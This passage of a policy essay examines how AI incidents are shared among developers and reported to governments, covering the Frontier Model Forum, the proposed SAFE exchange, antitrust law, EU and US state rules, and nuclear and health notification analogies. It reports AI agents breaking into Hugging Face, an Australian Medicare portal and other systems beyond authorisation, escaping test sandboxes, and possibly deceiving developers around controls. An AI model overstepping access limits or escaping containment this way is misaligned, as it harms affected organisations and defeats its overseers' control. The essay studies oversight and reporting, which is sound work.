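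The information then goes to the other members in confidence, under legal terms meant to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security. These include testing their own models for the same weakness, improving their safeguards, planning for incidents and producing training data to close a known safety gap. They may not use it to improve their products generally. That limit is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's new model is unusually good at finding software flaws can't forget it when planning the next training run.

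Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says these exchanges improved members' models and helped the Forum write guidance and build tests for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These are the Forum's own claims, and the report doesn't say how much members shared or how quickly. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

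The commenter still thinks the channel is useful, because a company's lawyers might let it show worrying research to five rivals but would never let it publish that research. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep at least one channel small.

Testing rivals' models directly would give a company more reason to trust what those rivals report. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract that would let them stress-test each other's commercial models, with each promising not to keep the other's data. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal OpenAI research model, which Anthropic could not have tested under those terms.

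### Sharing against copying

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel protects the companies' revenue as well as the public. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information about unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Many developers distil their own models, but the three companies forbid others to distil theirs to build competing products. They hoped that sharing information would help them detect large-scale copying, identify who was behind it and stop it.

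There is a safety case for sharing information about distillation. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can use those abilities without the safeguards. But US officials also estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year, and the copied models often compete on price. The companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

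Each of the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if it posed no danger to anyone. None of them had to admit a mistake, because all were reporting something that outsiders had done to them. The episode shows that the channel can work when sharing information serves both safety and profit. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would use the channel to report that its own agent had escaped.

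### SAFE: a wider exchange for incidents

On 4 August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft came after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Hugging Face, which had just suffered such a break-in, helped to write it.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report: unauthorised access to someone else's system, breaches of confidential information, and cases where an agent keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. It would not matter whether the agent, or the people running it, believed that the target was a simulation. The process would go roughly as follows:

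- The member preserves the evidence, including the agent's prompts, its use of tools and the permissions it had.
- It tells affected organisations as soon as possible. Customers must hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where legal and security constraints allow.
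- It reports within 90 days on what it has fixed.

SAFE would then analyse the reports together, look for failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations. Its governance would be independent, with no single vendor in control, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Government agencies could observe but not control it. (Reports that the law requires companies to make to governments are a separate matter.)

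These deadlines help only if a developer notices what its agent has done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that it was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A duty to notify the victim could not have shortened those five days unless OpenAI had found out sooner. An exchange that also took reports from victims might have shortened them, because someone could have compared the logs from both sides.

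In September SAFE was still a request for comments on the alliance's website. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two developers whose agents had prompted SAFE, belonged to the alliance. SAFE offers no safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that a company will not be penalised for what it reports. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. Security staff, who have swapped information about attackers for decades, may be willing to do so, but company lawyers will probably want a written promise of legal protection.

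Security experts outside the alliance also want something like this. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Better information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, though information sharing is further from their business than projects such as auditing. The sample is small, and security experts may be inclined to value security projects.

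The agenda calls for dedicated systems, which usually take the form of an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies in one industry warn each other of attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a centre for AI. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than start new ones, because trust takes time to build. He is not neutral, since he runs one of the existing channels, and it has only six members.

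### Banks and pilots

American banks and other financial companies set up their information-sharing centre in 1999, a year after President Clinton asked critical industries to organise against cyberattacks. It now has thousands of members in many countries. A bank that detects a new attack can warn the others, anonymously if it prefers, and specify how widely the warning may be shared. Regulators encouraged banks of all sizes to join. Because the same criminals attack many banks, a member that shares warnings can expect to benefit from those of other members.

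The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with a harder case, in which people report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which doesn't run an airline or punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

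Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA. NASA removes their names before passing anything on, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had no other in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

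| | Financial centre | Aviation system | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies | Individuals | Six developers | Member organisations |
| Who receives the reports | A non-profit serving its members | NASA | The other members | An independent exchange |
| Typical subject | An outsider's attack | The reporter's own error or near miss | Jailbreaks, threats, capabilities | A break-in by the member's agent |
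| Protection | Anonymity, plus a statute for cyber-threat data | Confidentiality and a limited waiver of penalties | Contract and confidentiality | Confidentiality |

SAFE's supporters and the Linux Foundation both cite NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as a model, but they confuse it with crash investigation. Nvidia's Justin Boitano, for example, compares an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. Crash investigators use flight recorders and have legal powers to obtain them, whereas NASA receives written accounts from volunteers, mostly about flights that landed safely. SAFE would ask developers to volunteer the kind of evidence that crash investigators can compel. The break-ins on its list are also closer to accidents than to near misses, so a developer reporting one would be admitting to the kind of event for which aviation offers no waiver of penalties.

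AI companies face common attackers, one of the conditions that made the financial centre work. This helps to explain why they cooperate on jailbreaks and distillation. But they lack the protections that persuaded pilots to report their own mistakes. No agency can promise an engineer at a frontier developer that an honest report of a mistake will go unpunished. Under the SAFE draft, the organisation files the report, so managers can decide whether to submit one.

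Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. Among roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, one pilot's wrong turn is difficult to trace. If a report to an AI exchange described a thousand escaped agents attacking a software platform, others in the industry could guess whose agents they were. A legal safe harbour may therefore matter more for AI than it did for aviation.

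### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint commitment to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Exchanging information may raise the same problem, depending on what the companies exchange and what they do next.

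If company A discovers a jailbreak and sends it to company B, it is sharing technical security information, which is unlikely to be illegal. If A tells B that its next model, due in March, can design a pathogen, B learns about a danger, but also about A's progress and release date, which competitors normally should not discuss. If both agree to release nothing until they have solved the problem, they may have excellent reasons, but they have also agreed to withhold a product from their customers.

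Sharing safety information has an official precedent in US policy on cyber-threat data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of such data was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant technical details such as the signature of an attack, not prices, output or business plans. Congress added a temporary statutory exemption for cyber-threat data in 2015. Neither the statement nor the exemption settles whether competition law allows companies to agree on a joint delay.

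In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad waiver that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI considered collective safety more important than getting an exemption first, and that he revealed his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He pointed out that airlines and aircraft makers had cooperated on safety for decades.

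Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is suspicious of requests for an antitrust waiver. He warned of "moat digging", in which a few leading companies would write rules that keep everyone else out. Officials who agree with him on little else also see no need for a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a proposed plan.

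These assurances cover most of what the Forum's members now share, but statements by officials don't stop private lawsuits. By 21 September AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their public support for "pacing the frontier" was an illegal agreement, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit concerns slowing down rather than exchanging jailbreaks, but it may make company lawyers cautious about both. The official guidance also has a gap, because the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Its successor opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, but months after comments closed in May, the agencies had issued no replacement, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

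People familiar with the distillation episode told reporters that the companies held information back because they weren't sure what the law allowed. The companies' uncertainty is understandable, because three companies that together shut out a cheaper competitor might be defending their models from theft or defending their prices, and a court would have to decide which.

A narrow law seems the best way to let companies share safety information, and Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one. Their limited exemption would cover data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reports that it was said to be part of the annual defence bill, which lawmakers in late November still hoped to pass by the end of the year. The exemption would protect a warning about a dangerous model but not an agreement to delay one. As described, it is not clear that it would cover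 an AI agent that escaped without an attacker's help.

### Who is left out

The Forum's six members include neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any developer from outside the United States. The Forum plans to try sharing safety information with other frontier companies, but has not named them. SAFE, by contrast, includes many of the companies that AI agents might break into but few of the developers that make those agents. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups and could pass lessons between them if the Forum's confidentiality terms allow it.

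Independent researchers have trouble getting their findings to everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) points out that a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, yet researchers who find one may tell a single developer or nobody, partly because they lack legal protection. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a system that sends one report to every affected organisation. In July 2026 the system was a demonstration, and only a few organisations were receiving reports.

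Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, benefit most from warnings they receive before release, because they can't recall copies already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once. After an open-weight model is released, the people who most need warnings are those who host and run it. SAFE would suit them better than the Forum does, because its rules apply to both open and proprietary systems and its members include cloud companies.

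Chinese developers are the hardest to include. Most of them release open-weight models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model through distillation. The Forum's members see them as one of the threats to share information about. An American company would also have to consider export controls, on which Meserole has asked the government for clearer guidance. It would have reason not to give a working jailbreak to a rival suspected of extracting its model's abilities.

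Sharing lessons about containment carries less risk. At Anthropic, for example, a test network stayed connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. A rival would learn very little about building a stronger model from a report of that mistake, but the report might help a developer in Shanghai or San Francisco stop an agent from escaping. Chinese developers could read SAFE's published recommendations, but neither SAFE nor the Forum gives American companies a way to learn of a near miss at a Chinese laboratory.

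## How AI incidents are reported to governments and across borders

Companies may warn one another in confidence without ever telling a government, and a government may hear of an incident without ever telling the country where it happened. A complete reporting process has six stages. Someone detects the event, and someone classifies it by deciding whether it is serious enough to report. The developer tells its home government, and either the developer or that government tells the affected state. Someone then publishes an account, and other developers and governments learn from it. Reporting of the 2026 incidents was held up at almost every stage.

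### Detecting and classifying an incident

A developer may not notice for months what its own agents have done. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

People outside an AI company sometimes detect incidents involving its systems. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as their own notice board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers later counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but declined to say when, so the public cannot tell whether the company reported promptly.

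However, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, so OpenAI may or may not have broken the rule.

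*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident by what the developer had claimed, whereas proposals for AI incident regimes usually start from harm. It counts any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", its argument that the system does not endanger national security. A developer that had claimed its test network was sealed would have to report an AI agent's escape from it, even if the agent harmed nobody. The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to tell a government agency, which could then coordinate an emergency response.

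### What the law requires

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The United States has no comparable federal requirement, so its rules come from the states.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
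| EU code of practice, which developers may sign to show compliance | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The same | The same | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which Illinois's SB 315 defines identically | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a public-safety authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
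| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn another country. The EU Act comes closest. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to Article 78(5), which lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the Union with which they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Sharing is optional, so the Commission could receive a report about an uncontrolled AI agent in Brazil and lawfully keep it to itself. Arnold and Llerena also criticize some American state laws for restricting what a state may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal models, so an Illinois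 agency could hold a warning sign that it has no power to act on.

General international law may also require governments to warn others of dangers they know about. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters that it must have known were there. Nobody has tested whether the same reasoning applies to a government that knows about an escaped AI agent.

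The American definition also leaves out most of the 2026 incidents. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets the requirement that the behavior not be deliberately elicited. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to show, since the monetary damage was limited and nobody was hurt. They conclude that the break-in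 was arguably not reportable. A developer would need to investigate the event thoroughly to know whether it had to report it, yet the purpose of the report is to give the government that kind of information. Even where the duty applies, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report safety failures and surprising capabilities, including those in models the public cannot yet use. A company could send a brief notice first and the details later if writing a full account would distract it from containing the damage. That seems a sensible compromise, because a brief notice takes little effort and gives officials a reason to ask questions.

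The EU AI Act has a different gap, because it mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has called the Act sufficient for rogue AI systems.

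### Hugging Face: twelve days

Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to 9 July 2026, so Hugging Face disclosed it a week after it began. The public had the main facts twelve days after the start, when OpenAI accepted responsibility.

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August. According to Hardwareluxx, it then found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked both for more information, including details of their security and monitoring. On 17 October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating both companies.

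A coalition of AI policy leaders wrote to the Trump administration to ask for an independent investigation of an OpenAI security incident, with outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). An air crash would not require such a letter, because American law already makes a federal board responsible for investigating it.

### The Medicare portal: 97 days

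The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline below comes mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Dates are in Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, gave the date of the access as 18 June.

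| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, obtains public and non-public files from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, or earlier | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at a mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
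| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the incident "low" in impact, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |

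OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident, and another 29 passed before any Australian official could have known about it, 83 days in all. Some of the first delay is understandable, because the company's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the next 29 days are harder to excuse. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notice was "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

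The Australian government added nine days to the delay. The agency's staff first checked that the weakness was real, and nobody thought of the AI Safety Institute until a ministerial adviser asked about it on a Saturday afternoon. The adviser asked partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Officials were also in no hurry to publish. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to say anything in public without mutual consent.

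Albanese said that the OpenAI agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law on reporting. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that an incident report should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The same article cites government sources who thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law.

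### The scientists' registry

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Nichols (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the scientists want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure, and want the reports eventually made public. In the meantime, they want developers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet during testing.

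The letter does not specify who must report, by when, or who could see the registry before publication. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would include incident reporting, so at least one government is interested. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat to humanity. He may be right, but a registry is well suited to engineering failures because it lets other engineers avoid repeating them.

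Existing international records of AI incidents depend on journalists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects press articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. Its entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses the monitor's data to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of this increase must come from greater press interest in AI. Because the monitor relies on news reports, it could not have included the Medicare incident before the prime minister announced it.

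An international registry would also need governments to collect incident reports in their own countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

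Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats had asked questions.

Governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in a quantity that matters for another state's radiological safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then keep adding information, such as the likely cause and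 the weather that will carry the release. The convention has more than 130 parties.

Two features of the Convention would suit AI. The duty to notify falls on the state that has jurisdiction over the operator, wherever the damage occurs. An equivalent rule for AI would make the United States responsible for warning Australia about OpenAI's agent. The duty also begins before anyone is hurt. But each state judges whether its own accident is significant enough to report, and notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI agreement might well have a similar exception for military systems.

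The Convention's record is hard to judge because serious releases are rare. The most awkward case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. The doses in Europe were harmless, so Russia could perhaps have argued that the Convention did not apply even if the material was Russian.

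In both cases other countries knew that something had happened because they could measure radiation in the air. Governments have no such instrument for detecting AI agents. A government can search its own computer logs, but Australia evidently did not notice this agent until OpenAI wrote to report it. A duty to notify therefore matters more for AI than for radiation, and would be easier to evade.

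### Grading an incident

People can disagree about what "low impact" means, and nuclear regulators address this problem with a shared severity scale. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two accidents rated level 7.

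Countries rate their own nuclear events by the harm to people and the environment, the spread of radiation inside the plant, and the number of layers of protection that failed. The third criterion lets them grade a near miss above zero. On a similar scale, the Medicare incident would rate low for harm but higher for failed protections, because a model without its usual safeguards got past a government's access controls and its developer took weeks to notice. Services Australia, the agency concerned, graded only what happened to its own portal.

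A severity scale helps officials and journalists compare events, but it takes time to reach a final rating. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later. If governments had to warn others only after the final rating, the warnings would come far too late.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, don't wait for certainty. They bind 196 states. Each must have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour, and health authorities should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. For this they use the test in Annex 2, which has four questions:

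1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza, without applying the test. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask a state to verify them, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

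The system worked fairly well in April 2009, when the United States reported its first two cases of a new swine flu within days of identifying them. The influenza subtype was on the list, so officials had little to argue about.

The WHO's system for reporting outbreaks worked badly in the winter of 2019–20. On 31 December the health commission in Wuhan posted a notice on its website about 27 cases of pneumonia. The WHO learned of the outbreak from that notice and a disease-alert mailing list, rather than from a notification by Beijing. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, a day or so late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced most of the virus by then, but the full genome became public only on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent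 panel later concluded that the WHO could have declared it eight days earlier, and that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what happened.

So a missed deadline accounts for only part of the failure. The Regulations did not let the WHO enter Wuhan without China's consent and set no penalty for withholding information, and even a timely warning would have reached governments that were slow to act. Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that expects its AI companies to lose foreign customers after each notice has a similar reason to withhold reports.

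### The Medicare incident in a four-question test

The following adaptation changes the questions as little as possible and applies them to what OpenAI could have told the US government on 12 August.

| Health question | AI version | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Did the event cause serious harm or come close to it? | Probably no: OpenAI found no sign of access to personal data |
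| Unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something that nobody had authorised or expected? | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Did the event cross a border, or could the same system do the same abroad? | Yes |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might other governments restrict the system or its developer? | Unclear |

Two answers are yes, so the United States would have had to give notice. The deadline would have depended on when the government learned of the incident, because the health rules bind countries, not companies such as OpenAI. The next table uses the reporting periods in American state laws to estimate when that would have been, although those laws would not have covered an incident without injuries. It then adds 48 hours for the assessment and 24 hours for the notice, on the assumption that an international contact point forwards the notice to Australia immediately.

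| When the developer must tell its government | Latest date for notice to Australia | Days earlier than 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15 August | 26 |
| Within 72 hours, as in New York | 18 August | 23 |
| Within 15 days, as in California | 30 August | 11 |

Even the fastest of these would have left Australia uninformed for 57 days after the access. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days. A staffed contact point in Canberra could have saved most of the nine days it took the news to get from a mailbox to the prime minister's office.

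The result also depends on how officials read the questions. By 12 August OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their agents, so an official who asked only whether this one was unusual might have answered no. That would have left only one yes, which is too few to require notice. Read this way, the test would stop catching such incidents just as they became common. Officials can avoid this problem by asking whether anyone had authorised the agent's conduct.

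"Spread" is just as ambiguous. A virus can pass from one patient to the next, but the Medicare agent stopped when its task ended. The danger to other countries was that more copies of the same model would run under the same conditions. An official who focuses on the agent would consider the event over, while one who focuses on the model would expect that it could recur anywhere OpenAI's agents can reach. With an open-weight model, almost any dangerous flaw would count as spreading.

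The health rules also require a state to assess events within its territory, but it isn't obvious where this incident took place. The files were Australian, the developer was American, and the computers running the agent could have been in a third country. The nuclear rule, which is based on jurisdiction over the operator, gives a clearer answer. Neither regime helps much in deciding how many events to report. The 3,103 agents on the German wiki could count as one event or thousands, and a government that received thousands of notices would soon stop reading them.

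The list of diseases that always require notice may be the most useful part to copy. An AI list could begin with any unauthorised entry into another government's computer systems, so the Medicare case would have required notice without any test. Someone would still have to decide whether to include failed attempts. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that, according to a laboratory that monitors AI activity, an agent tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. Canada would presumably want the agent's home government to report that attempt too.

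## Warning channels between rival governments

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australian officials about its agent, but the delay caused mostly embarrassment because Australia and the United States are allies. If the agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether the United States was attacking. A direct channel is a line of communication for such moments, which two governments set up in advance and try to keep open when they trust each other least.

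### What a channel can do

A government can use a channel to warn the other side of a danger, deny that it meant harm, or ask for help. If AI agents had escaped, help could mean sending logs of the break-in, or the addresses of the computers running the agents so that somebody could switch them off. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he found it unclear how either government would now assure the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

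A government that had attacked a rival on purpose would also deny it, so a warning sent before the rival notices anything is more believable than a later denial. As a hypothetical example, suppose American AI agents turn up in a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials start from a 20% chance that the United States sent them on purpose. Suppose also that the American government would warn China before anyone there noticed the agents in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, because a warning spoils the attack. An early warning should then lower the officials' estimate to about 2%. A denial after China has found the agents should leave the estimate close to 20%, because the American government would send one whether it was guilty or innocent.

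If no warning comes, the chance of an attack rises to 37%. A working channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, even though a government may be silent only because a developer doesn't know what its agents have done or hasn't reported it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

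### What a channel needs

The two sides need to agree on a *trigger*, a description of the events that call for a message. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier US-Chinese talks covered incidents that reach the level of national security, a phrase each side could interpret as it chose.

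Each side also needs a named office that is staffed day and night. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly. The duty officer therefore has to know whom to contact at any hour.

A fixed message format saves time and prevents translation errors. A first message about an escaped agent could state only which system it is, which networks it has entered, when that began, whether its operator has stopped it, and whom to call.

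A government that receives a warning should have a duty to answer, even if its first answer only acknowledges the message. Otherwise the sender can't tell whether the other side is studying the warning, is ignoring it or never saw it.

Both sides also need some protection for what they disclose. A warning reveals a failure of control and perhaps the abilities of an unreleased model, while a reply reveals what the victim's defences detected. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect this information.

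### Geneva and Lima, 2024

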